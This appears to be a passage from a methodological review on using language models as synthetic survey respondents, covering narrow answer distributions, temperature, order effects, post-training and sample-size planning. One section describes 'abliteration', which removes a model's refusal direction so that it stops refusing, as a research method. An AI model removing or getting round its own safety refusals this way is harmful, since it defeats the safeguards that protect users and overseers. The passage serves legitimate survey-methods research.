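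When Gemini answered without a persona, its similarity to the human distribution was 0.91, higher than with full demographics, and its average rating was close to the human 4.0. But its ranking score dropped from 91 to 15.5 percent. With the best single set of anchors instead of the average of all six, the score dropped from 92 to 50 percent. A method can therefore match the distribution of customers' ratings without simulating any customers. This worked here because the 57 products had similar human distributions, so one generally favourable distribution fits all of them.

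Maier and colleagues conclude that without a detailed persona, the models rate everything positively and make too little use of the product description. But the written answers did contain some information about the products, since the ranking score was 64 percent when Gemini converted the same texts by follow-up rating. The participants also differed from survey to survey, so a persona may improve the ranking partly by indicating which products had, for example, poorer customers. The two runs cannot distinguish this effect from better use of the product description.

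All nine authors work for PyMC Labs, the firm that developed the method, or for Colgate-Palmolive, which sells personal care products. They adjusted the anchors by hand on the same 57 surveys they used for the test, so the method would probably score somewhat lower on a new survey. With new anchors, Gemini reached a similarity of 0.81 in a single run on a second question, about how relevant the product was to the participant. This suggests that the improvement isn't limited to purchase intent, although the products and participants were the same.

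### Describing a distribution instead of drawing from it

A more direct test is to ask the model for the distribution itself. Jang and colleagues, whose random-number experiments showed that GPT-4o hardly randomizes, also tested it on 100 five-point questions from Pew Research surveys. They used 100 personas, each with a race, sex, age, education, income and party.

In a test of how much one persona's answers vary, GPT-4o answered 20 of the questions 50 times each as five different personas. It gave the same answer all 50 times in 57 of the 100 persona-question pairs. In 80 of the pairs, one answer made up more than 90 percent of the replies.

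Jang and colleagues then compared two ways of estimating the American public's answers. They collected a single answer from each of the 100 personas, and separately asked the model once, without a persona, what percentage of people would choose each option. The total variation distance from Pew's results was 0.46 for the personas' answers and 0.22 for the estimated percentages. The typicality theory in *Verbalized Sampling* predicts the same benefit, and the prompt from that paper did about equally well, at 0.23.

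The choice of personas does not explain the gap, since copying them from the people who had answered each question still gave a distance of 0.48. The description was closer to Pew's results even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst (0.34 against 0.49), so its advantage is not limited to topics the model describes well. Three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters showed the same advantage.

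GPT-4o therefore has more accurate information about public opinion than its answers as individual personas suggest. But Pew publishes its results, and a model asked for percentages may reproduce some of them from its training data. Its estimates for a new question, or for a group that nobody has surveyed, could be much less accurate. The model also gives separate percentages for each question rather than answers from individual respondents, so a researcher cannot use them to find out whether people who worry about crime also distrust the courts.

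Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not make single answers random. In a test with artificial options, Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and to answer A if it was below 0.7 and B otherwise. In 200 attempts, all its numbers fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. When the model instead stated the probabilities and ordinary software drew the answer from them, the results were close to the target.

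### Why a higher temperature does not help

Raising the temperature achieves little because the model prefers one option so strongly. A model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit. If the scores of the two leading options differ by $g$, then at temperature $T$ the odds between them are

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2}=e^{g/T}.$$

When Jang and colleagues asked for A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, the gap between the two scores was 14.75. At the usual temperature of 1, this makes the odds in favour of A about 2.5 million to one. At the maximum of 2, they are still about 1,600 to one. Solving for odds of 7 to 3 shows where the required temperature of about 17 comes from:

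$$T=\frac{14.75}{\ln(7/3)}\approx 17.$$

No single higher temperature would work for every question either. The same calculation gives a temperature of about 7 for a target with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and more than 50 for one of the five-option targets. Temperature also applies to every other word in the model's vocabulary, so at 17, tens of thousands of irrelevant words would have a real chance of being chosen instead of a scale number.

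The gaps on real survey questions are probably smaller, since GPT-4o gave more than one answer for 43 percent of the pairs. Temperature still had little effect on those questions. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 reduced the distance to Pew's results only from 0.48 to 0.46 on a subset of 13 questions. In the product surveys, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 increased the similarity of GPT-4o's direct ratings from 0.26 to 0.29.

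### The order and wording of the options

Models may also respond to features of a question unrelated to its content. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the US census bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, without personas, and recorded the probability of each lettered option. All the models they checked for a bias towards the option labelled "A" showed one, and it was strongest in smaller models. GPT-2 could appear to represent a mostly male or a mostly female population, depending on whether "male" or "female" came first.

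Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over different orders of the options. Base models' averaged answers were close to an even split on almost every question, including those on which nearly all Americans give the same answer. Instruction-tuned models' answers differed more from question to question, but were still more evenly split than people's. The averaged answers were therefore too varied, whereas personas' answers are usually too narrow. Some social groups also looked well represented only because their own answers were closest to an even split.

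*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested whether nine models react to question wording as people do, using five response biases known from survey research. No model followed the human pattern on all five, and every model also changed its answers after edits that don't change people's answers.

Newer models still have these weaknesses. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) reports more than 167,000 simulated interviews with nine models, using World Values Survey questions with ten kinds of changes to their wording and answer options. Every model favoured the last option in the list. Larger models were generally more stable, but rephrasing a question still changed their answers.

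Order effects are a poor explanation for moderate answers, though. The first and last options on a rating scale are usually its two ends, so a model that favours either should give more extreme answers. In Song and Hong's Korean study, reversing the order of the categories also restored almost none of the missing "not at all" answers.

A middle option does not explain the narrowness either, because a model can settle on another answer when there is no midpoint. The Korean scale had no neutral category, and its synthetic answers were still too narrow. Jang and colleagues also tested three small open-weight models on 24 Pew questions with two, three or four options. On the four-option questions, which have no single middle option, the personas' answers were 0.30 to 0.44 away from Pew's results, while the models' descriptions were only 0.18 to 0.24 away.

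### Using order effects to add variation

Since the order of the options and the wording of the question affect a model's answers, researchers can vary both deliberately. Jang and colleagues gave each persona a randomly chosen order of the options, one of three phrasings of the question and one of three positions for the persona text. This reduced GPT-4o's distance from Pew's results from 0.46 to 0.36, or 21 percent, without extra calls to the model. Order and phrasing each produced more than half of the improvement when varied alone, and together they produced nearly all of it. Changes to spacing and punctuation had little effect.

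When most members of a sample give the same answer, almost any added variation brings the sample closer to the public. This is a particular concern because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that averaging over orders pushed the answers toward an even split. Jang and colleagues therefore checked whether differences between Democrats and Republicans survived. Across 25 questions, the correlation between the synthetic and the real party gap rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and the share of questions on which the gap had the right direction rose from 64 to 76 percent. Pure noise would not have produced these improvements. On two-option questions, however, one of the small models' distance from Pew's results rose from 0.15 to 0.22, so the method can also add too much variation.

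The added variation does not make individual answers more believable. Two personas with identical profiles may now differ because one received the options in ascending order and the other in descending order. This may not matter for an estimate of the whole public, but it would mislead a researcher who wants to know why respondents disagree, because some of the disagreement would come from the prompt.

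### Rewording questions with an approved answer

More variation does not remove a pull toward socially approved answers, so some researchers have tried to reduce it through the question itself. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, simulated 5,441 respondents to the American National Election Studies with two Llama 3.1 models and GPT-4.1-mini. They used ten questions on subjects such as gun regulation, refugees and government help with health insurance, where more spending counted as the approved answer. They compared the original questions with four alternatives:

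- a reworded version in neutral language that asks what "this respondent" would think
- a version with the meaning reversed
- an added instruction to reason analytically
- an added request for sincerity.

Rewording the questions brought the answers of two of the three models closer to the human distribution and made the approved options less dominant. Reversing the meaning had mixed effects, and the two added instructions did not help systematically. Most of the average improvements depended too much on the particular questions to support a general claim, as expected with only ten.

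Asking about the respondent in the third person, with no other rewording, was the simplest change and the most dependable. It reduced the lean toward approved answers in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, and in the Llama model it also brought the whole distribution closer to the human one. Survey researchers use a similar technique with people, who are more candid when a question seems to be about somebody else.

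However, approval may not have been the problem. On every question with an approved answer, left-leaning Americans choose that answer more often. A model with a political lean would produce the same pattern, and third-person wording might work by making the persona's politics influence the model's answers more.

### Choosing between equally flattering statements

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, changed the answer format instead of the wording. In a forced-choice questionnaire, the respondent says which of two statements fits better. If the statements are "I keep my promises" and "I enjoy new ideas", both sound good, so a respondent who wants to make a good impression has no reason to prefer either. The answer can still show whether the respondent is more conscientious or more open to experience.

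Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each of 98 personality statements was. An optimization procedure then formed 30 pairs, each made up of two statements that were about different Big Five traits but nearly equally desirable. Respondents compared the two statements in each pair on a seven-point scale, from the left one being much more accurate to the right one being much more accurate. In the ordinary version, they rated the same 60 statements one at a time.

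Nine models answered both versions as 50 personas whose prompts described their levels of all five traits, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to make the best possible impression. On the ordinary scale, the second instruction significantly shifted the scores in the flattering direction for all five traits in all nine models. With the matched pairs, only four of the 45 shifts were significant. The ordinary scale usually recovered the personas' intended traits better, but most correlations between intended and measured traits were still at least 0.50 with the pairs. The pairs may have done worse partly because the models gave 30 answers instead of 60.

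This is strong evidence that matched pairs make it harder for a model to fake a good impression when told to, but weaker evidence about ordinary synthetic samples, in which nobody asks the model to fake. The personas also stated their traits, whereas most persona prompts contain only demographics, and a forced choice cannot supply the missing traits. Nor does it measure how widely people's answers would spread across an ordinary five-point item, which is what many researchers want to know.

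### Models that return a probability for every answer

A more thorough solution would keep the individual personas but give each a full distribution. This became easier in the autumn of 2026, when several companies began to offer what they call decision models, which return a probability for each point of a rating scale and write no text. In their follow-up to the Lithuanian audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 14 of these models on the same 100 employees and 68 items about work.

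For one employee and the statement "I can plan my work so that I finish it on time", the model Jev 1.13 assigned 1, 15, 53, 30 and 1 percent to the five answers from "never" (1) to "always" (5). Most analyses need one answer per person. A researcher can round the average, 3.15, to 3, or take the most likely answer, which is also 3. A researcher can also draw an answer at random using these percentages, which gives 3 about half the time and 4 about 30 percent of the time.

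Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored each kind of answer from 0 to 1 on how well it reproduced the distributions of the single items and the pattern of correlations between them:

| Source of the answers | Item distributions | Pattern of correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Decision models, rounded average | 0.59 to 0.78 | 0.15 to 0.66 |
| Decision models, most likely answer | 0.54 to 0.81 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
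| Decision models, random draw | 0.83 to 0.96 | 0.05 to 0.46 |
| Median of 47 text-generating models | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| The 100 real employees | 1.00 | 0.92 |

For every model, the percentages averaged over the 100 employees were much closer to the human distributions than the rounded answers were. Random draws from the percentages preserve most of this advantage, while rounding leaves a typical item with only 24 to 59 percent of the human SD.

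But random draws damage the relations between items. The software draws each answer separately, so once the profile is fixed, an employee's answer to one item has no connection with the answer to the next. Two items can then correlate only through differences between profiles. If profiles account for a share $s$ of the variance in each item, and the average answers to the two items correlate at $r$ across profiles, the drawn answers correlate at

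$$r_{\text{drawn}}=r\,s.$$

For Jev, $s$ is about 0.16. Even if its average answers to two items were perfectly correlated, the drawn answers would correlate at only about 0.16, compared with an average correlation between items of 0.25 among the real employees. With 100 respondents, chance moves each correlation by about 0.1, which hides most of the pattern. Mercury Decide, which has the largest $s$ (0.30), kept the most of its pattern.

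Rounded answers avoid this noise, but 33 of the 47 text-generating models still reproduced the correlations better than any decision model. The decision models mostly placed each employee higher or lower on everything, with little distinction between, say, vigour and dedication. Text-generating models answer the whole questionnaire in one reply, so they can base later answers on earlier ones, though their answers are usually too coherent.

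The comparison between the two kinds of model does not isolate the effect of the answer format, because the models, prompts and languages also differed. GPT-6 Luna is available in both forms. Its score for the correlation pattern was 0.57 when it wrote its answers and 0.34 when it returned probabilities and the researchers rounded them, while its score for the item distributions hardly changed. The prompts were still not identical, and the two services may not run exactly the same model.

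The new format also does not stop a model from misreading an item. Microsoft-Decision-1 gave "I usually resist new ideas" an average rating of 3.86, while the employees gave it 1.86. The model also treated most other negative statements as if they were positive.

### Predicting the individual employee

Probabilities also allow a fairer test of how much a model can infer about one person, because the model no longer has to give a single answer. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared each forecast with the employee's real answer, using a score that penalizes probability more the further it is from that answer. As a benchmark, they used the same forecast for every employee, based on how often the 163 other employees in the survey had chosen each answer.

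All 14 models had larger errors than this benchmark, by 6 to 55 percent, mainly because their average forecast differed from the real workforce's answers. Text-generating models also gave too narrow a range of answers. When the researchers used 20 repeated answers per persona as a forecast, the errors of 31 such models were 41 to 104 percent larger than the benchmark's. Full distributions were therefore more accurate than repeated single answers, but less accurate than a forecast based on how other employees answered.

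Mixing the decision models' forecasts with the benchmark removed nearly all of the excess error. The best mixtures gave the model a weight of only 5 to 25 percent, and none was clearly better than the benchmark alone. A regression trained on the 163 other employees, using the same profile facts, reduced the error by 1 percent. This also suggests that the profile is of little use for predicting an employee's answers.

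This also limits how well any answer format can reproduce the correlations between items. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė drew answers at random from the regression's forecasts, the item distributions scored 0.99 and the correlation pattern 0.03. Real answers correlate largely because people differ in ways the profile does not record, such as whether they like their job. A better format can correct the distribution of a single item, which requires knowing only how the group as a whole answers. To reproduce individual differences and the correlations between items, a model needs more information about each person or has to invent a consistent character for them.

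## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

A base model and the assistant that developers make from it share an architecture and pretraining text, so if the assistant's answers are narrower, post-training is the likely cause. Accuracy optimization and typicality bias both predict this difference, and an inability to draw at random also predicts it to a lesser extent. Guessing from scarce information does not predict it, because it should narrow the answers of any model that gives its best guess.

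Base and post-trained models are hard to test in the same way, though. A base model continues text, so it may respond to an instruction by writing more instructions, while a post-trained assistant may reply to an unfinished sentence with a comment instead of completing it. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, measured this problem in base and post-trained versions of six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral. Each prompt introduced a person who liked, disliked or felt neutral about some group, and stopped where the person's opinion of that group should follow.

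When the base models and assistants received the same text, about 40 percent of the assistants' replies moralized and two thirds contained remarks made as an AI assistant. Each occurred in about 1 percent or less of the base models' replies. Telling the assistants not to editorialize or respond as an AI assistant reduced the share of replies with assistant remarks to almost a quarter, but the assistants and base models then had different prompts.

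Even with this instruction, the assistants expressed hostile opinions less often than the base models. A third of the prompts described a person who dislikes the group. About a third of the base models' replies contained something negative about the group, compared with 9 percent of the assistants'. The same tendency would remove answers from the unfriendly end of a rating scale. When the groups were political parties, however, base models and assistants expressed the stated opinion about equally often.

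A base model's answers can also look realistic only because they are widely spread. The averaged answers of the base models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested, for example, were close to an even split, which contains no information about people. Finally, post-training has several stages, and comparing only the first and last versions of a model does not show which stage changed the answers.

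### A loss of variety at every stage

Jang and colleagues compared base models and assistants on artificial tasks, without personas or survey questions. They told each model to choose among options with stated probabilities and repeated the request 200 times. The five targets were an even choice among five numbers, a fair coin, a 70/30 choice and two uneven distributions over five options. The table gives the average total variation distance between each model's choices and the targets. The last two rows give calculated distances for two simple strategies.

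| | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Always choosing a most likely option | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Choosing evenly among the options | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The assistant version of Qwen2.5 had the same distance as the first strategy on all five targets, so it had evidently lost all its variety. The base models were close to the second strategy, so their low distances mostly reflect spread-out choices and are little evidence of whether a base model can follow a requested distribution. The base models did make some use of the stated probabilities, since their distances on the 70/30 choice were between 0.03 and 0.15, while an even split would be 0.20 away. In one clear exception to the general pattern, the assistant version of Llama came within 0.02 of the 70/30 target, closer than its base model did.

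According to public descriptions, Mistral's developers trained this assistant on example replies, without human preference ratings. If so, its result means that raters' preference for familiar text, the typicality theory's explanation, cannot be the only reason that assistants lose variety.

OLMo-2, a family of open models, allows a closer look because its developers released a version from every stage:

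| Version of OLMo-2 | Distance from the targets | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 | |
| After training on example replies | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| After training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies | 0.411 | 0.090 |
| After reinforcement learning on answers that software can check | 0.442 | 0.031 |

The first two stages contributed about equally, and the last one much less. But each stage started from the result of the one before, so the table cannot show what any stage would do to a base model. The order of importance may also differ in other model families. Skobelev and colleagues cite 2026 work by Karouzos and colleagues in which some families lost most of their variety during training on example replies and others during training on preferences.

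Jang and colleagues tested whether any further training would have had this effect. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, which starts from the same base model as the Qwen2.5 assistant but was trained on trillions more tokens (words or pieces of words) of text without instructions. Its distance from the targets was 0.168, slightly lower than the base model's 0.203. Instruction tuning raised the distance to 0.540.

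Their most direct test changed nothing but the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Subtracting the base model's weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$ from the tuned model's weights $\theta_{\text{tuned}}$ isolates the update that instruction tuning made. Jang and colleagues then added this update back in fractions:

$$\theta(\alpha)=\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

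The model is the base model at $\alpha=0$ and the tuned model at $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=1.25$, the update is a quarter larger than in the tuned model the developers released.

| | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=1.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, update from example replies only | 0.236 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, full instruction tuning | 0.198 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The distance grew with the size of the update, as did the probability of the favourite answer, which rose from 0.59 to 0.95 in Qwen. Every mixture received the same prompt, so differences in prompting cannot explain the trend. Those differences may explain part of the earlier gap, since the fully tuned Qwen scored 0.459 here and 0.540 in the main comparison.

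These results are strong evidence that instruction tuning reduces variety in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters when the prompt states the probabilities. A persona prompt with a Likert item doesn't state them, so the model has to infer how people who fit the persona answer. GPT-4o also repeated itself when it answered Pew questions as a persona, but Jang and colleagues had no base version to compare it with.

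### Questions that divide people

For real survey questions, the largest comparison comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, who combined 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas and economic choices. A model has to predict how a group's answers divide among the options. Its score on question $i$ is

$$S_i=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TV}(P_i,Q_i)}{\overline{\mathrm{TV}}(P,U)}\right),$$

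where $P_i$ is the human distribution, $Q_i$ is the model's prediction, and the denominator is the average distance between people's answers and an even split $U$ in that dataset. A perfect prediction scores 100, and always predicting an even split scores 0 on average.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and sorted the questions by how much people disagree, measured by normalized entropy. For $K$ options chosen with shares $p_k$, this is $-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k/\ln K$, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers are evenly split. Where people mostly agree, instruction tuning improved the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement increased ($r=-0.94$) and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8. On the most divisive questions, the base models did better.

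Many attitude items fall in the entropy range where base models do better. In the earlier example, the real employees' answers about workplace changes have an entropy of 0.96. For the entropy to fall to 0.8, more than half the respondents would typically have to choose the same one of five answers.

The pattern fits the idea that post-training narrows a model's predictions, but the score would produce much the same pattern if base models could not predict how people answer. Suppose an even split is 0.3 away from the human answers on average. On a divisive question where it is only 0.1 away, predicting an even split scores 67. On a question with broad agreement where it is 0.6 away, the same prediction scores −100. A base model that always predicted an even split would therefore appear to be good at predicting disagreement. The real base models did only slightly better than that, since the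 best one scored 15.9 overall.

Hu and colleagues also tried to separate the benefits of instruction tuning from its harms with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They estimated that the tuned models lost a fairly small 1.74 points from narrower (lower-entropy) predictions and gained 6.46 points from everything else that tuning changed.

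Hu and colleagues read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the option letters, but asked the tuned models to write percentages. Models usually do better when they describe a distribution than when they draw single answers from it, so this choice favoured the tuned models. The narrowing would probably have looked worse if the tuned models had answered as one persona at a time.

Instruction-tuned models with more than about 10 billion parameters had higher overall scores than their base models, but among smaller models the base model often scored higher. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 assistant scored −21, much worse than an even split. The models that Jang and colleagues tested are in this smaller class, so their results may overstate the harm that post-training does to larger models.

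Lyman and colleagues compared both versions of each model with individual people's written answers. In an earlier study, Americans had written four words describing Democrats and four describing Republicans. The models did the same for personas based on 1,322 of these participants. One pair of models failed at the task, which left five pairs. GPT-4o rated the words.

The assistants used more positive and less extreme words than the base models. People's words were less negative than the base models' but more negative than the assistants', so post-training overcorrected the base models' negativity. By making the words less extreme, it also moved them further from people's. Both people and base models described Republicans in more negative and extreme terms than Democrats, and post-training largely removed this difference.

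In other respects the assistants were more realistic. They referred to social groups about as often as people did, while the base models did so too often. The assistants' words also made it easier to tell which party a persona supported, which brought them closer to people in most pairs. Post-training can therefore make answers milder while making them follow the persona more closely, as in samples that are narrow but stereotyped. However, these results come from four free-text words rather than a rating scale, and the base models and assistants still needed different prompts.

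### Removing the refusals

Researchers can remove a single product of post-training from the assistant instead of going back to the base model. Ku and colleagues did this with refusals in their study of Taiwanese voters, using a method called abliteration. When a model refuses a request, its internal activity shifts in a characteristic direction. Abliteration removes that direction, so the model mostly stops refusing but keeps the rest of its training.

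| Model | Exact answers, original | Exact answers, refusals removed | SD ratio, original | SD ratio, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 45.2% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 52.0% | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% | 45.4% | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The ratio of predicted to human SD rose slightly in one model and fell in the other two, by a third in Gemma3. If caution about sensitive topics were the main reason for narrow answers, the ratio should have risen in all three.

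Results were inconsistent even on the most sensitive question, which was about independence from China or unification with it. The share of exact answers fell from 28 to 19 percent in gpt-oss but rose from 12 to 18 percent in Gemma3. Ku and colleagues conclude that the effect of safety training has to be checked for each model.

The experiment provides little evidence about post-training as a whole, because the models without refusals were still assistants that had learned from example replies. Removing a direction can also damage a model in other ways, which may be why accuracy fell in two of the three models. The study's prompts also contained much more information than a demographic persona does.

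### Exaggerated correlations inside the model

Synthetic respondents are often too coherent as well as too narrow. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (ICML 2026), Hsu, Chou and Chen looked for the origin of this coherence inside 14 base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model received a real person's answers to one psychological scale and predicted that person's answers to six others, repeating this for 272 people.

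The predicted scales correlated in the same pattern as people's, but more strongly. The correlations were still too strong after Hsu and colleagues corrected the human figures for measurement error.

They then examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. For each psychological trait, they looked for a direction in these activations that separates high scorers from low scorers. In the large instruction-tuned models, the directions for related traits were arranged much as the traits are related in people. The base models showed no such arrangement. The more pronounced the arrangement was, the more a model exaggerated the correlations in its answers ($r=0.68$), and model size did not explain this link.

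This suggests that instruction tuning, at least in larger models, organizes what a model has learned about people so that personality traits go together more consistently than they do in real people. That would explain why synthetic respondents who score high on one trait so reliably have the traits that usually go with it. With only 14 models, however, the link might reflect some other difference between them.

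Hsu and colleagues also compared how strongly the models exaggerated correlations internally and in their answers. On a scale where 1 means correlations as strong as in people, the internal values ranged from 1.38 to 1.77 and the answer values from 0.53 to 1.53. Some models therefore answered less coherently than their internal activity would suggest. The internal values should be treated with caution, because the measuring method produced a value of about 1.3 by itself on synthetic data with a known structure. After they subtracted this amount, the differences between models still predicted how strongly their answers exaggerated the correlations ($r=0.88$).

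The study is relevant to why the answers are too coherent, but because it doesn't measure spread, it doesn't directly address why they avoid the ends of the scale.

### Training on people's answers

If post-training narrows a model's answers, training on real survey answers might widen them again. Skobelev and colleagues tried this with four small instruction-tuned models and three surveys: the US General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Each training example contained a demographic persona, a question with lettered options and the answer one real person with that profile gave. For each model, they trained added weights that amounted to less than 1 percent of the model's size.

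To compare variety, they divided the chance that two of the model's answers are identical by the same chance for people:

$$R=\frac{\sum_a q_a^2}{\sum_a p_a^2}.$$

Here $q_a$ and $p_a$ are the shares of the model's and the people's answers that fall on option $a$. A ratio above 1 means too little variety. In the example about workplace changes, two real employees agree 22.5 percent of the time and two synthetic ones 55.5 percent, so $R$ is about 2.5. The median ratios before and after training on all available answers were:

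| Model | Before, General Social Survey | Before, World Values Survey | Before, Election Studies | After, all three surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 1.00 to 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.99 to 1.02 |

About 3,000 examples were enough to bring every model within 10 percent of the human level on every survey. Fewer examples sometimes moved a model further from that level. Early in training on the General Social Survey, the ratio for Qwen3.5 2B rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before falling again.

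Qwen3.5 2B's answers varied about as much as people's from the start, but they were spread differently across the scale, with a median distance from the human distributions of at least 0.32 on every survey. After full training, the median distance for all models was between 0.06 and 0.11, so their answers had become more accurate as well as more varied.

The experiment shows that language models can give a realistic range of answers to a Likert item. Training on example replies reduced variety in the OLMo-2 results, but Skobelev and colleagues used essentially the same method and increased it, probably because their examples were different. Developers usually show an assistant one good reply to each request, whereas survey data contain many people's different answers to the same question. The experiment does not show why the models' answers were narrow in the first place, since enough new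 training could widen them whatever the cause.

Other researchers train on the distribution of a group's answers instead of on individual answers. The two approaches aim at the same result. If $m$ people with one profile give the answers $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and $\hat p_a$ is the share who chose option $a$, then

$$-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\ln q_{a_i}=-\sum_a\hat p_a\ln q_a.$$

The left side is the usual training loss for individual answers, and the right side is the cross-entropy between the group's distribution and the model's. Both are lowest when the model's probabilities equal the group's shares. In 2025, Cao and colleagues and Suh and colleagues trained models on survey data to predict such distributions, and the predictions moved closer to the distributions of real groups.

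### New questions and new groups

A model that has learned the answers to a particular survey is of limited use, because a researcher who has those answers does not need the model. Skobelev and colleagues held some respondents out of training, and the models' answers were still about as varied as those respondents' answers. But the questions and demographic groups were the same as in training, so this does not test whether the improvement extends to new ones.

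Other studies suggest the gains from training on survey data partly carry over to new surveys and questions. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Xie and colleagues in which training one model on 1,000 survey records made its overall results more realistic on surveys it had not seen. But in their October 2026 follow-up, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė describe a study by Kim and Lee, who trained a model on past waves of the General Social Survey. The model predicted individuals' missing answers well, but did less well on questions the survey had never asked.

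Centaur is a family of Llama models trained on data from many psychology experiments. Hu and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Centaur scored 8.5 on SimBench, better than its base model but well below the ordinary assistant version, which scored 16.6. Centaur kept the base model's ability to represent disagreement, while the assistant did best on questions with broad agreement. Training on human behaviour in one kind of task thus improved performance on others, but less than general instruction tuning did.

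Cao and colleagues tested countries that were absent from the training data, and Suh and colleagues did the same with social groups. Both found improvements over untrained models, though Cao and colleagues' models still struggled, especially with new questions. Predicting a new group's answers seems easier when the question is familiar, which makes sense because the model has already learned roughly how people divide on it.

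### Newer releases

Companies revise their post-training with every release. To test whether newer models answer more realistically, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used their Lithuanian work questionnaires to compare the newest release in each of ten product lines with the newest one in their original audit. The newest release scored lower in eight lines, about the same in one and higher in one. In five lines the drop was larger than chance variation between samples would explain, and no line improved by that much.

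| Product line | Earlier release | Newest release | Change in score | Change without the mediation part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.8: 0.74 | 5.5: 0.61 | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| OpenAI, flagship | GPT-5.5: 0.61 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 0.51 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| OpenAI, small | GPT-5.4 mini: 0.74 | GPT-6 Luna: 0.62 | −0.12 | −0.03 |
| Grok | 4.3: 0.71 | 4.7: 0.61 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Kimi | K2.7 Code: 0.80 | K3: 0.64 | −0.16 | −0.07 |

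Much of the decline comes from the noisiest part of the score, which measures whether attitudes affect performance through engagement. Without that part, the newest release still scores lower in nine of the ten lines, but most of the drops are small. Of the five lines in the table, only OpenAI's flagship declines by as much as it did on the full score. The small OpenAI model and Kimi changed size class between releases, so their releases are not directly comparable. The results are good evidence against steady improvement, but weaker evidence of a general decline.

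Changes in spread are more relevant to narrow answers than changes in the total score. The SD of a typical item was 0.56 times the human value across the 36 older models and 0.46 times across the 11 newer ones, a fall from 31 to 21 percent of the human variance. The newer models also chose the endpoints for about 2 percent of answers, compared with 4 percent for the older ones. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė made these comparisons after seeing their first results, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

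They suggest that post-training for assistant use may increasingly favour moderate answers, but they did not test this. Successive releases can also differ in size, architecture and pretraining text. To separate these causes, a researcher would need the base versions of both the old and new releases.

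## Effects on conclusions about populations

Researchers use survey answers to calculate averages for the public, differences between groups and relations between attitudes. Narrow answers distort some of these statistics badly and others hardly at all, so whether a synthetic sample is usable depends on which statistic the researcher needs.

### Effect sizes and margins of error

Suppose that managers and other employees differ by 0.3 points on a five-point item, and that a synthetic sample reproduces this difference exactly. Within each group, the SD is 1.1 among real people and 0.6 among synthetic respondents. Researchers usually divide a difference by the SD, which gives the standardised difference $d$. They also use $d$ to plan studies. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

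$$n\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}.$$

| | Real people | Synthetic sample |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the groups | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| SD within each group | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Standardised difference | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| People needed per group | about 212 | about 64 |
| Standard error of a mean from 1,000 respondents | 0.035 | 0.019 |

A researcher who relied on the synthetic sample would recruit 64 people per group, giving the real study only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. If the study did detect the difference, it would overestimate it, because with groups this small an observed difference must be at least 0.38 points to be significant.

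The problem arises because the synthetic sample kept the gap between the groups but lost much of the variation within them, as best guesses do. If the model had shrunk the gap and the variation in proportion, the gap would be 0.16 points and the standardised difference would still be 0.27. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė list planning sample sizes among the likely uses of synthetic respondents. This use is one of the riskiest because the calculation depends directly on the SD.

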